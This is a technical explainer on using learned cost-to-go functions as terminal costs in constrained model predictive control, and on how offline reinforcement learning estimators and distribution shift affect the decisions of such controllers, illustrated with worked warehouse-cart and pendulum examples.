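# Learned value functions as objectives for constrained controllers under distribution shift

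## Controllers, constraints and the cost still to come

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures the condition of a system and sets something in response, such as the valve of a heating pipe, the motors of a robot arm or the cooling plant of an office block. Many controllers use optimisation to find, at each moment, the setting with the lowest cost among those that respect limits such as a maximum temperature or a minimum distance to an obstacle. The cost has to include what comes later, because a setting with a low cost now can lead to high costs an hour from now. Engineers can estimate this later cost from records of past operation. The estimate, called a learned value function, then becomes part of what the controller minimises.

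A limit holds as long as the model of the system is right and the solver finds an admissible answer, but the estimate is reliable only in situations the records cover. A controller that minimises the estimate may steer the system into other situations, or the world may change after the recording ends. In both cases there is distribution shift, meaning that the controller uses the estimate in situations unlike those it was learned from.

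### States, inputs and the cost-to-go

The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the *input* u is what the controller sets. For a robot arm, x holds the joint angles and speeds, and u holds the motor torques. The *dynamics* x⁺ = f(x, u) give the next state. Each time step has a *stage cost* ℓ(x, u), for example the distance to a target plus a penalty for effort. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an input to every state.

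The *cost-to-go* of a policy, also known as its value function, is the total cost that remains when the system starts in state x and follows π from then on:

V(x; π) = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + ℓ(x(2), u(2)) + …, with x(0) = x and u(k) = π(x(k)).

If the dynamics are random, V is the expected total cost. Many authors also multiply a cost k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that an infinite sum of costs stays finite. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (Bøhn, Gros and colleagues, 2021) uses γ = 0.97, which reduces a cost fifty steps ahead to about a fifth of its size.

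A *hard constraint* is a condition that every admissible decision must satisfy, whatever it costs. A *soft constraint* only adds a penalty when the system violates it, so an optimiser will accept a violation if enough savings lie on the other side. Writing the hard constraints as c(x, u) ≥ 0, Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, place them inside the equation that defines the lowest achievable cost-to-go, V⋆:

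V⋆(x) = min over u of [ ℓ(x, u) + V⋆(f(x, u)) ], subject to c(x, u) ≥ 0 and f(x, u) ∈ Ω.

This is the Bellman equation. The lowest total cost from a state is the cost of the best next step plus the lowest total cost from the state it leads to. Ω is the set of states from which a finite total cost is still possible under the constraints. Requiring the next state to lie in Ω guarantees *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if the constrained problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Without discounting, V⋆ plus any constant would also solve the equation, so Jordana and colleagues fix the constant by setting V⋆ to zero wherever the system can rest at no cost.

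Suppose a warehouse cart stands in cell 3 of a corridor, and cell 0 is the loading dock. Each time step away from the dock adds 1 to the cost, and the motor can move the cart by up to two cells per step. The cart needs two steps to reach the dock, so the cost-to-go from cell 3 is 2. A speed limit of one cell per step removes the two-cell moves from the minimisation, and the cost-to-go rises to 3. This matches the Bellman equation, V⋆(3) = 1 + V⋆(2) = 1 + 2.

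### Model predictive control

For a corridor with four cells anyone can fill in V⋆ by hand. For a robot arm with a dozen state variables nobody can compute it exactly. Model predictive control (MPC) avoids the full computation by planning only from the state in which the system currently is. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, traces the idea to 1963 and its first successes to chemical plants in the 1970s, whose slow processes left the computers of the time enough room to calculate. The basic loop is short:

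1. Measure the current state x(0).
2. With the model f, compute the inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) that give the lowest predicted cost over the next N steps while satisfying every constraint.
3. Apply only the first input, u(0).
4. Wait one time step, then start again from the new measurement.

Discarding most of each plan looks wasteful, but the fresh measurement lets the next plan correct for disturbances and for errors in the model.

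The number N is the *horizon*. It has to be short because the solver must finish before the next input is due. Jordana and colleagues compute a new plan for their arm a hundred times a second, and each plan covers ten steps of 50 milliseconds, or half a second. Bøhn and colleagues note that the computation grows at least in proportion to N. However, too short a horizon makes the plans shortsighted and can make the system unstable.

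What lies beyond the horizon still matters, and a *terminal cost* F stands in for it. Step 2 of the loop then minimises

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N)).

The ideal choice for F is V⋆. Applying the Bellman equation N times produces exactly this sum with V⋆ at the end, so a planner with the true V⋆ as its terminal cost loses nothing by looking only N steps ahead. This holds even for N = 1, where the *one-step controller* minimises the current stage cost plus the cost-to-go of the next state. In practice F is an approximation, the *learned value* V̂, and a longer horizon makes the decision depend less on V̂. In a simulated pendulum with limited torque, Jordana and colleagues measured a total cost of 4.57 with a one-step horizon, 4.50 with ten steps and 4.41 with twenty, all with the same V̂.

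Their experiment with a real arm shows what the terminal cost contributes. The arm had to move its tip back and forth between two targets with a thin rod fixed between them. Without a terminal cost, the controller tried to pass under the rod and got stuck. Every way round the rod raised the cost within the half second that the plan covered, so staying put had the lowest planned cost. With V̂ as the terminal cost, the controller lifted the arm over the rod and reached the target. Its running cost at first rose faster than the stuck arm's, because the detour took more speed and torque, but later came out lower. Both controllers had the same model, constraints and starting guess for the solver.

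Combining a cost-to-go that covers the whole state space with an optimiser that improves one trajectory at a time is an old idea. In 1993 Atkeson, in *Using Local Trajectory Optimizers To Speed Up Global Optimization In Dynamic Programming*, applied it to swinging a motor-driven pendulum upright. The pendulum can go straight up, move away from the goal first, or rock back and forth to gather momentum. Each is better than similar trajectories, and only a cost-to-go that covers more of the state space can rank them. In 2013 Zhong, Johnson and colleagues, in *Value Function Approximation and Model Predictive Control*, fitted cost-to-go functions to data from MPC runs and used them as terminal costs.

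### What the records contain

Jordana and colleagues trained V̂ on states that they sampled and solved with a model. Operators of existing plants and vehicles often have logs instead. A *logged trajectory* is a sequence of entries, each with a state, the input that followed, the stage cost and the next state. The people or controllers who chose those inputs are the *behaviour policy*. There may be several of them, and the analyst may not know how any of them decided. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this situation in its definition of the problem. Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn a policy from such a fixed set of records, without trying anything out.

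*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) explains that the behaviour policy chose the inputs recorded in the log and led the system into the recorded states. The *support* of the data is the region of states and inputs that the logs cover. If the operators of a cooling plant always kept the chilled water between 6 and 9 degrees, the log holds no evidence about 12 degrees. If a state occurs thousands of times in the log but always with the same input, the effect of any other input in that state is also unknown. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, explains that offline learning is harder than learning by trial because nobody can test a prediction about an action that the behaviour policy did not take.

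Hard constraints do not close these gaps. If the plant's equipment can tolerate water from 5 to 14 degrees, a constraint that protects the equipment will admit that whole range. The set of admissible decisions is therefore usually larger than the support of the training data, and outside that support the optimiser relies entirely on V̂'s extrapolation.

Distribution shift can arise in two ways. In *controller-induced shift*, the system visits different states because the new controller makes different decisions from the behaviour policy. For example, a car's records might all come from a cautious driver who never exceeded 50 km/h on a winding road. A new controller that takes the same bends at 70 km/h produces states that the records do not contain, even though the road is the same. In *environment-induced shift*, the dynamics, demand or costs change after the recording, as when the road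 ices over, even if the car is still driven as cautiously as before.

An engineer can detect shift caused by the controller before the car moves by comparing planned speeds with recorded ones. Unless the state includes the road surface, a similar comparison may miss ice, because every measurement can stay within its recorded range while the car responds differently.

The robot arm offers a mild case of environment-induced shift. Jordana and colleagues trained V̂ with the rod close to one orientation, then turned the rod well outside that range. The controller no longer reliably found a way around it, but the collision constraints, which do not depend on V̂, still held. In a related test, where the arm followed a moving target, the measured distances sometimes fell slightly below the limit because the solver had not fully converged. The arm stayed clear of the rod because the safety shapes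 in the model were somewhat larger than the arm itself.

### Costs and rewards

Control engineers usually minimise costs, while most work on reinforcement learning maximises rewards. Everything here is stated as a cost. A reward is a negative cost, so converting results from rewards to costs flips every sign and reverses every inequality.

| In rewards | In costs |
|---|---|
| Maximise the expected return | Minimise the expected total cost |
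| Overestimated value | Cost-to-go too low: an *optimistic error* |
| Lower bound on the true value | Upper bound on the true cost-to-go |
| Conservative value estimate | Cost raised where data are scarce: *pessimism* |

The second row comes up most often. *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on how many advertisements to show a user, warns of severely overestimating the value of state-action pairs outside the data. For a controller that minimizes cost, this means the estimated cost of unfamiliar decisions can be much too low.

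### Three gaps between the wish and the number

A controller that minimises V̂ can go wrong although every constraint holds, and there are three separate places to look for the fault.

One gap lies between the *intended objective*, which is what the people who deploy the controller want, and the stage cost in the records. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write that the user specifies the reward function, which defines what the learner should achieve, and the algorithm only works out how to achieve it. If a warehouse's stage cost counts the cart's time but its operators also care about blocked aisles, the logged costs won't reflect that second concern. Even an exact V⋆ would then measure the wrong objective, and more data of the same kind would not help.

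The cost-to-go of the logged policy also differs from that of the best policy. Suppose the cart's logged driver moved on in only half of the time steps, chosen at random. Each cell then took two steps on average, so the recorded costs from cell 3 add up to about 6, when 3 was possible. Logs contain these totals rather than the optimal ones because, as Atkeson pointed out, the environment supplies no examples that pair a state with its optimal cost. The discrepancy can be harmless. A one-step controller in cell 3 that uses the driver's figures compares moving on, at 1 + 4 = 5, with waiting, at 1 + 6 = 7. It correctly moves on, even though the driver's figures are double the optimal ones. The discrepancy does harm when the driver was clumsy in only one place, because the records then overstate the cost of going through that place, and the new controller may avoid a route that it could have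 used well.

Finally, the fitted function V̂ differs from whichever cost-to-go it is meant to approximate. For example, the corridor might have a dead-end siding next to cell 3 that no logged cart ever entered. The siding's true cost-to-go is at least 4, since a cart must come back out before it can go anywhere else. If V̂ is 1 there, the controller compares 1 + 1 = 2 for the siding with 5 for moving on, and turns into the siding without breaking any constraint.

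Analysts can measure part of this last gap by comparing V̂ with the totals in the log, but a close match is no evidence about the other two gaps and does not show that this one is small. Zhong and colleagues fitted the cost-to-go of a simple pendulum with less than 1% error on the training data, yet the fitted function had a slope at the goal, where it should be flat. On a double pendulum, the slopes were much too small at some critical states. An optimiser follows slopes, so such errors can mislead it even where the values are nearly right. The fitted functions still helped on both pendulums. On the acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor only at the elbow, only one of three fitting methods beat plain MPC with any consistency, and only at very short horizons.

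## Estimating a cost-to-go from logged trajectories

V̂ may approximate either the behaviour policy's cost-to-go or the optimal cost-to-go, depending on the data and the fitting rule. Two estimators fitted to the same log can therefore give different costs for the same state.

Work on learned values for MPC draws on three kinds of data. An *operating log* is a set of logged trajectories from a real system. *Solved problems* are states chosen by an analyst, each with an optimal plan and cost that a solver computed using a model, as Jordana and colleagues did for their arm. *Self-generated rollouts* are trajectories that a planner produces, usually in a simulator. An analyst with a model can solve or simulate more cases wherever V̂ is weak, but an analyst with only an operating log has to accept its gaps. Many papers on "learned value plus MPC" use solved problems or rollouts, so their results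 do not carry over directly to operating logs. Offline reinforcement learning does use fixed logs, but its experiments mostly rely on benchmark logs from simulated robots, such as D4RL.

### Adding up the recorded costs

Suppose a warehouse cart must get from a shelf to the loading dock. It can take a long way round, or drive to a junction and from there either go down a ramp or wait for a lift. The cost is time in minutes, without discounting, and the log holds three runs:

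| Run | Recorded moves | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shelf to junction, lift to dock | 1 + 5 | 6 |
| 2 | shelf to dock by the long way | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | junction to dock by the ramp | 1 | 1 |

The simplest estimator, called Monte Carlo estimation in reinforcement learning, adds up the costs from each recorded state to the end of the run and fits V̂ to the totals. The totals from the junction are 5 and 1, so V̂(junction) = 3. The totals from the shelf are 6 and 3, so V̂(shelf) = 4.5. Both values estimate the behaviour policy's cost-to-go because they average the costs that resulted from the operators' own decisions.

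A one-step controller at the shelf then computes a cost of 1 + 3 = 4 for the junction and 3 + 0 = 3 for the long way, so it takes the long way. Going through the junction and then taking the ramp would have cost only 2.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that such totals are unbiased, because they contain only costs that occurred, but require complete runs. They can also be noisy. A total over a hundred steps includes the chance events at every step, so the totals from two runs that start in the same state may differ widely.

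### One-step temporal-difference fitting

Temporal-difference (TD) fitting does not wait for the end of a run. For each log entry it moves the estimate a little towards a target made of one recorded cost and the current estimate for the next state:

V̂(x) ← V̂(x) + α [ ℓ(x, u) + γ V̂(x⁺) − V̂(x) ].

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. Fitting one estimate to another is called *bootstrapping*. Repeated passes through the log propagate the costs backwards from the dock to the shelf.

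In the example, TD fitting again estimates a cost-to-go of 3 at the junction. Its estimate at the shelf is 3.5, the average of 1 + 3 and 3, compared with 4.5 from summing. The only cart that drove from the shelf to the junction then waited for the lift, but run 3 contains a lower-cost route from the same junction, and TD fitting uses both. The estimate of 3.5 makes better use of the evidence if one policy produced all the runs and chose by the current state alone. But if one operator always waits for the lift and another always takes the ramp, it reflects a mix of the two behaviours that neither operator followed.

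This difference disappears with enough data from a single policy. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which estimates a robot's chance of success instead of a cost, shows that the two methods' targets have the same average but different noise. In its tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, TD estimates tracked task progress better than estimates from complete runs.

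For states with many variables, a neural network replaces the table of values. *VIPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits the behaviour policy's value to a log by minimising the squared gap between V̂(x) and ℓ(x, u) + γV̄(x⁺). V̄ is a slowly changing copy of V̂, used so that the target does not jump with every update. *VIPO* also computes the same value from a learned model of the dynamics. If the two values differ, the model is probably wrong, and the training procedure corrects it.

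*TD-CD-MPPI* (Crestaz, de Matteis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same TD update to self-generated rollouts for a four-legged robot. The method collects the states in which sampled plans end, runs the planner again from those states, and fits V̂ to the resulting transitions. V̂ therefore approximates the planner's own cost-to-go, and the training data, unlike an operating log, cover the states in which the controller will later evaluate V̂. The method also treats constraints as soft, giving less weight to the later rewards of a plan that violates them.

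### Fitted Q-iteration and the inputs nobody tried

Summing and TD fitting leave the operators' habits in the estimate. Fitted Q-iteration aims at the best policy instead. It estimates Q(x, u), the total cost of applying input u in state x and acting as cheaply as possible afterwards. Each round computes a target for every log entry and refits Q̂ to the targets:

target = ℓ(x, u) + γ · min over u′ of Q̂(x⁺, u′).

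The minimum replaces the operator's next input with the one that currently looks cheapest. On the cart's log, with every Q̂ starting at 0 and the minimum running over recorded inputs only, the calculation takes three rounds:

1. All targets equal the recorded costs. At the shelf, the junction gets 1 and the long way 3. At the junction, the ramp gets 1 and the lift 5.
2. Driving from the shelf to the junction now gets 1 + min(1, 5) = 2. The other figures stay the same, because those moves end at the dock.
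3. Nothing changes.

The best cost from the shelf is therefore 2, although no recorded run from there had a cost that low. The method joined the start of run 1 to run 3, which researchers call stitching. Summing gives the junction a value of 3, the average cost of what operators did there, while fitted Q-iteration gives it a value of 1, the cost of the better choice. This difference of 2 is enough to reverse the decision at the shelf.

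Now suppose the junction also has a service door that no operator ever used. The door is admissible, so the minimum includes it, and its Q̂ stays at 0 because no log entry updates it. The estimated cost-to-go is then 0 at the junction and 1 at the shelf. If the door is locked and trying it costs 8, a cart that follows these estimates from the shelf incurs a total cost of 9. A neural network would extrapolate a different value for the door, but wherever that value is too low, the minimum selects it and bootstrapping passes it on to earlier states.

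Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the ordinary target does not exist for an untried input, because the log holds neither its cost nor its next state. They use a learned model's prediction instead and then limit the result. In terms of cost, the limit keeps the estimate for an untried input from falling more than slightly below that of the best input the data support in that state. In the example, the door's estimated cost could then be no lower than about 1.

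If the designer has a trusted model f and knows the stage cost, as in MPC, the target for taking action u in state x is ℓ(x, u) + γV̂(f(x, u)). The designer may still lack a reliable V̂ for the next state, f(x, u).

Errors can also accumulate over long tasks, because each target contains the error of the next estimate. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared Q-learning with one-step targets and with *n-step* targets, which add up n recorded costs before using Q̂. The one-step version accumulated large errors relative to the true optimal values, and n-step targets reduced them. However, the n recorded costs include those of poor decisions. A two-step target from run 1 assigns 1 + 5 = 6 to the move towards the junction, which ignores the option of taking the ramp.

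*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that every suboptimal input inside the span adds a systematic bias. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) adds that it is then unclear which policy's value the result represents. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) describes one current alternative, which is to assign a value to a whole sequence of inputs. The figure of 6 is correct for the sequence "junction, then lift" and is wrong only if an analyst reads it as the cost of the junction alone. A fixed sequence length also has drawbacks, so the paper makes the length flexible.

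### Implicit Q-learning

In-sample methods look for the best policy without evaluating untried inputs during training. The best known is implicit Q-learning, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). It fits two functions. Q̂(x, u) is an ordinary least-squares fit to ℓ(x, u) + γV̂(x⁺). V̂(x) is a fit to the Q̂ values of recorded inputs, with an *expectile loss* that weighs errors unequally. In costs, the loss for one entry is

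w · (Q̂(x, u) − V̂(x))², with w = τ if Q̂(x, u) < V̂(x), and w = 1 − τ otherwise.

With τ = 0.5, costs above and below V̂ get the same weight, and V̂ is the average cost-to-go over the operators' inputs, which is the behaviour policy's value. With a larger τ, inputs with a cost-to-go below V̂ get more weight than those above it, so V̂ moves down towards the lowest cost-to-go among the recorded inputs. *HOFLON* (2025), on starting up industrial processes, describes the same range from the average to the best value that the data support.

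At the junction, the recorded costs are 1 and 5, and the loss is smallest at V̂ = τ · 1 + (1 − τ) · 5. For τ = 0.7, V̂ is 2.2. From the shelf, the estimated cost is then 3.2 through the junction and 3 by the long way, so the long way is still preferred. For τ = 0.9, V̂ is 1.4 and the estimated cost through the junction falls to 2.4, so the junction is preferred. The decision changes at τ = 0.75. The service door has no influence at any τ because the log contains no entry for it.

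| Estimator | V̂(junction) | V̂(shelf) | Choice at the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed costs | 3 | 4.5 | long way |
| One-step TD | 3 | 3.5 | long way |
| Fitted Q-iteration, recorded inputs | 1 | 2 | junction |
| Fitted Q-iteration, with the untried door | 0 | 1 | junction |
| Implicit Q-learning, τ = 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.06 | long way |
| Implicit Q-learning, τ = 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.46 | junction |

A τ close to 1 looks attractive here only because the example has no noise. If an input occurs once in the log and its cost was low by chance, its Q̂ is too low, and a high τ pulls V̂ down toward it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and avoiding noise from small samples.

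Implicit Q-learning also protects the step from values to decisions. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes the usual version, which obtains its policy by imitating recorded inputs, with more weight on those that did better than V̂. A constrained optimiser that minimises the same V̂ over every admissible input loses this second protection, even though V̂ was trained carefully.

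### What a single improvement can deliver

A designer who has only the behaviour policy's cost-to-go, V, can still improve on that policy. In every state, the minimum of ℓ(x, u) + V(x⁺) over admissible inputs is at most its average over the behaviour policy's choices, which is V(x). Summing these inequalities along the controller's trajectory cancels the intermediate values of V. If the stage costs are non-negative, the controller's total cost is therefore at most V at the starting state.

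The argument holds only if V is exact, the model is correct, and the constraints still allow the inputs the operators chose. If a new hard constraint forbids one of those inputs, the lowest cost among the remaining inputs may exceed the operators' average cost.

In the example, the new controller's cost is 3 from the shelf, where the operators averaged 4.5, and 1 from the junction, where they averaged 3. It does not reach the optimum of 2 from the shelf, because its decision there assumes that the cart will behave like the operators once it gets to the junction. A second round would evaluate the new controller, find that the cost from the junction is now 1, and switch to the route through the junction. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) notes that a single improvement cannot guarantee optimal behaviour in general.

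Further rounds evaluate policies that the log does not contain, and errors can grow from one round to the next. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured the trade-off on D4RL, where a higher score is better. All variants included the same type of penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. On the log of a moderately skilled one-legged hopper, a single round scored 83.3, several complete rounds 53.0, and continuous alternation between evaluation and improvement 54.2. On the log of a simulated running robot that had acted at random, the single round scored lowest, with 6.9 against 13.7 and 16.3. Random inputs cover many alternatives, which gives later rounds data for evaluating new policies, while the value of random behaviour is a poor guide to what a competent controller could achieve. When the researchers mixed the running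 robot's random log with runs from a moderately skilled policy, a small share of skilled runs was enough to put the single round ahead.

Newer algorithms have raised the scores, although the experimental set-ups differ. Chen and colleagues report that VIPO, which makes many improvements inside a learned model, scores 107.7 on the moderately skilled hopper and 42.5 on the random runner. The 2021 result is therefore best read as advice to try a single improvement first, not as a limit on what further rounds can achieve.

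Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, ask whether several small improvements work better than one large one. They divide a fixed allowance for departing from the recorded inputs into up to four stages, each starting from the previous stage's policy. Across nine D4RL tasks with a small allowance, four stages averaged 69.1 and a single stage 66.6, a minor difference. With a medium allowance, four stages averaged 79.9 and a single stage 41.9.

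It is less clear why the stages help. In a control experiment, tying all later stages to the first policy instead of the preceding one raised scores by 0.73 points on average, though scores fell on some tasks. The first stage supplies the next inputs for the bootstrapped targets, and in the four-stage version it stayed closer to the recorded inputs, which may explain part of the benefit. With values from implicit Q-learning, longer chains collapsed on two logs of expert behaviour where one of the single-stage methods still did well.

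### Fitting to solved optimisation problems

With a model, an analyst can compute optimal costs directly and estimate the cost-to-go by ordinary regression. Orrico, Yang and Krishnamoorthy (2024), in *On Building Myopic MPC Policies using Supervised Learning*, did this for a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, concentration and temperature. They solved an MPC problem with a horizon of 140 steps from each of 1,719 states on a grid, recorded the optimal cost and first input, then fitted V̂ and used it in a one-step controller. V̂ approximates the optimal cost-to-go for that model, stage cost and set of constraints, and does not depend on a behaviour policy.

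A plain least-squares fit had a mean squared error of 0.0515, but the controlled trajectories all circled the target without reaching it. A second fit also required V̂ to fall from each training state to the state that the optimal input leads to. It controlled the reactor better, although its error was 0.8199, about sixteen times as large.

The plain fit fails in a similar way to Zhong and colleagues' pendulum fits, which had accurate values but wrong slopes. Yang and Boyd (2023), in *Value-Gradient Iteration with Quadratic Approximate Value Functions*, fit the slopes directly. They argue that adding a constant to V̂ does not change any decision, and that correct slopes at a set of states also determine the nearby values up to a constant. Their method assumes linear dynamics with known random variation and a convex stage cost. It collects states by simulation and obtains the slope at each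 one as a by-product of solving the controller's optimisation problem.

Both methods need a model good enough to generate the training data, and any error in the model carries over to V̂. An analyst can also solve for the optimal costs of states from an operating log, but those costs come from the model, not from what happened at the plant.

### Inferring the function behind observed decisions

Inverse optimal control doesn't need recorded totals, because it looks for a function that would make the logged decisions optimal. In the control example in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011), the model, the stage cost and the hard limits on the inputs are known. The unknown is a matrix P in V̂(z) = zᵀPz, where z is the next state. The method chooses P so that the observed pairs of state and input violate the conditions for an optimal input as little as possible.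 This is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably.

In a one-dimensional example, let the next state be x + u, the stage cost x² + u², and V̂(z) = p·z² with unknown p. The best input is u = −p·x/(1 + p). If an operator chose u = −1 at x = 2, then p must be 1. Now suppose a hard limit prevents u from going below −1. The operator may have wanted to go further, so the same observation fits every p of 1 or more. A decision at a limit therefore gives only a bound on the slope of V̂.

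Even without constraints, the objective is ambiguous in other ways. A constant objective makes every admissible decision optimal, so it fits any logged trajectory of admissible decisions. Any increasing transformation of an objective that fits the data also fits. Fixing the known stage cost in advance removes much of this ambiguity.

Keshavarz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system with ten state variables and four inputs, under random disturbances. They inferred P from 100 steps of an MPC controller. Over 1,000 steps, the resulting one-step controller had an average cost of 173.4, compared with 173.0 for the MPC controller it imitated.

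A good optimiser made the decisions in this test. When a human operator makes them, V̂ reflects the operator's choices, whether or not they kept the stage cost low. It can also reflect preferences that the stage cost omits, such as keeping away from people, so it need not equal the future total of the recorded costs.

### Incomplete runs, discounting and missing information

Logs often end before the task does. If the recording of run 1 stops at the junction, the summed cost from the shelf is 1 instead of 6, and the average for the shelf drops from 4.5 to 2. Deleting unfinished runs can also bias the estimate, because long, high-cost runs are the most likely to be cut off. TD fitting can use the fragment because it needs only a value for the junction, which it can get from run 3. But that value is now 1, because the lift is no longer in the data.

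If no run continues from the last recorded state, the value there is a guess. The formal definition in *VIPO* sets it to 0. This is neutral when rewards can be positive or negative, but when costs are non-negative it is the lowest possible value, so a state where the recording merely stopped looks like the goal. A log should therefore distinguish runs that finished from runs whose recording stopped early.

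Discounting reduces the effect of a trajectory's missing end but introduces another bias. Suppose a controller can incur a cost of 3 now or 5 in ten steps. With γ = 0.90, the value that Crestaz and colleagues use, the later cost is discounted to 1.7, so the controller postpones. With γ = 0.99, it is discounted to only 4.5, so the controller acts now. If the operators care about the undiscounted total, postponing adds 2 to it, however accurately V̂ matches the discounted cost.

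Logs can also be misleading when operators acted on something they saw but nobody recorded. Suppose forklifts block the ramp half the time, and operators take the ramp when it is free and wait for the lift when it is not. Their average cost from the junction is (1 + 5)/2 = 3, which agrees with the log. But every recorded use of the ramp took 1 minute, because nobody drove into a blocked one. If taking a blocked ramp has a cost of 10, a controller that cannot see the forklifts and always takes the ramp has an average cost of (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, compared with 5 for always waiting for the lift.

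This is *confounding*, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the operators' decision and its cost. The estimate of 3 is correct as long as the operators stay in charge, but the estimate of 1 for the ramp is wrong for the new controller. The guarantee for a single improvement also fails, because it assumes that the recorded state contains what the operators acted on. In-sample methods don't prevent the error, because the ramp is well represented in the data. A longer log of the same kind would reduce the estimate's statistical uncertainty without correcting the error. An analyst can avoid the error by recording whether the ramp is free, or by having operators choose at random for a while.

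D4RL's robot-locomotion logs cannot be used to test for this problem, because the programs that produced them acted on the recorded state. A hardware experiment by Chen, He and colleagues (2026), *Closing the Loop on the Poppy Humanoid*, comes closer. They recorded 125 walking attempts by a child-sized robot in a safety harness and used them to learn its dynamics and a stage cost that penalises movements associated with falls. When fitting the dynamics, they left out everything from the start of a failed footstep onwards, because by then the strap was tight and the experimenter might have stepped in, so the recorded motion no longer showed what the robot did by itself. They could do this because they knew when help was possible, but in a plant's log an operator's manual correction may look like any other entry.

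## Minimising a learned cost-to-go under hard constraints

However an analyst has fitted V̂, it enters the controller in the same place, as the last term of an optimisation problem that a solver must finish before the next time step. From here on the letter H stands for the horizon, in place of N. A one-step controller (H = 1) measures the state x and solves

minimise over u: ℓ(x, u) + V̂(f(x, u)), subject to c(x, u) ≥ 0 and f(x, u) ∈ Ω.

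A controller with a longer horizon solves

minimise over u(0), …, u(H−1): ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(H−1), u(H−1)) + V̂(x(H)),

subject to x(0) = x, x(H) ∈ Ω and, for every k from 0 to H−1, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) and c(x(k), u(k)) ≥ 0.

The controller uses V̂ only to rank plans that satisfy the constraints, so a poor V̂ can make the controller slow or wasteful but cannot make a forbidden plan admissible.

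Some estimators, such as fitted Q-iteration, produce Q̂(x, u) instead of V̂(x). A designer can then add one more input, u(H), and let the solver minimise Q̂(x(H), u(H)), but the solver may select a value of u(H) that nobody has tried, as it may with the earlier inputs. The designer can instead set the last input with a learned policy π̂. *A view on learning robust goal-conditioned value functions* (Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues, 2025) does this, with Q̂(x, π̂(x)) as the terminal value.

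### One control cycle

The system from the inverse optimal control example is small enough to follow by hand. The next state is x + u, the stage cost is x² + u², and a hard limit keeps u between −1 and 1. Let V̂(x) = 1.618x², H = 2 and x = 10. One cycle then goes as follows:

1. The controller measures x = 10.
2. The solver starts from a guess. Usually this is the previous plan without its first input, which the controller has already applied, and with a new input at the end.
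3. The solver improves the guess. Doing nothing for two steps has a planned cost of 100 + 100 + 161.8 = 361.8. The best admissible plan applies −1 twice, which leads through 9 to 8 and has a planned cost of 101 + 82 + 103.6 = 286.6.
4. The controller applies the first −1 and discards the second.
5. The controller measures again. If a disturbance has pushed the system to 9.2 instead of 9, the next plan starts from 9.2.

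The solver evaluated V̂ at 8, two steps ahead of the measured state. To judge whether V̂ is reliable, an engineer therefore has to check the states where plans end as well as those the system visits.

### Wrong values and right decisions

The figure 1.618 comes from the same system without the limit. Its cost-to-go has the form px², and the best input is u = −px/(1 + p). Putting this input into the Bellman equation gives p = 1 + p/(1 + p), which simplifies to p² = p + 1, so p = 1.618. At x = 10, the unconstrained cost-to-go is 161.8 and the best first input is −6.18.

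With the limit, the system can move by only 1 per step, so it needs nine steps to get from 10 to 1, at a cost of 101 + 82 + 65 + … + 5 = 393. From 1 onwards the limit no longer matters, and the remaining cost is 1.6. The true cost-to-go at x = 10 is therefore 394.6, more than twice what V̂ predicts.

This large optimistic error does not affect the choice of input. A one-step controller with V̂ computes 232.1 for u = −1 and 246.3 for u = −0.5. The true totals are 394.6 and 441.9, so −1 has the lower total in both cases. The controller chooses the optimal input in every state. It applies −1 wherever the unconstrained input would exceed the limit, as would a controller using the true cost-to-go.

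Now suppose that, at x = 10 only, the controller can also end the task immediately at a one-off cost of 300. It estimates that continuing would cost 232.1, so it continues. The true cost of continuing is 394.6, which is 94.6 more than the cost of stopping. V̂ led to the right input before, but here it leads to the wrong decision because the cost of stopping lies between the estimated and true costs of continuing.

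A longer horizon corrects this, since each additional step replaces part of V̂ with costs that the solver computes from the model and the limit:

| Horizon H | Estimated cost of continuing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232.1 | continue |
| 2 | 286.6 | continue |
| 3 | 327.3 | pay the fee |
| 5 | 375.5 | pay the fee |
| 9 | 394.6 | pay the fee |

The example also limits the earlier point that adding a constant to V̂ changes no decision. That point holds when every option ends in a state that V̂ evaluates, because the constant then appears in every total. The fee ends the task, so its total contains no V̂. Adding 162.5 to V̂ everywhere would change none of the inputs, but it would make the controller pay the fee. Decisions to stop a process, call a technician or buy from outside at a fixed price all have this form, so they require V̂ to have the right level as well as the right slope.

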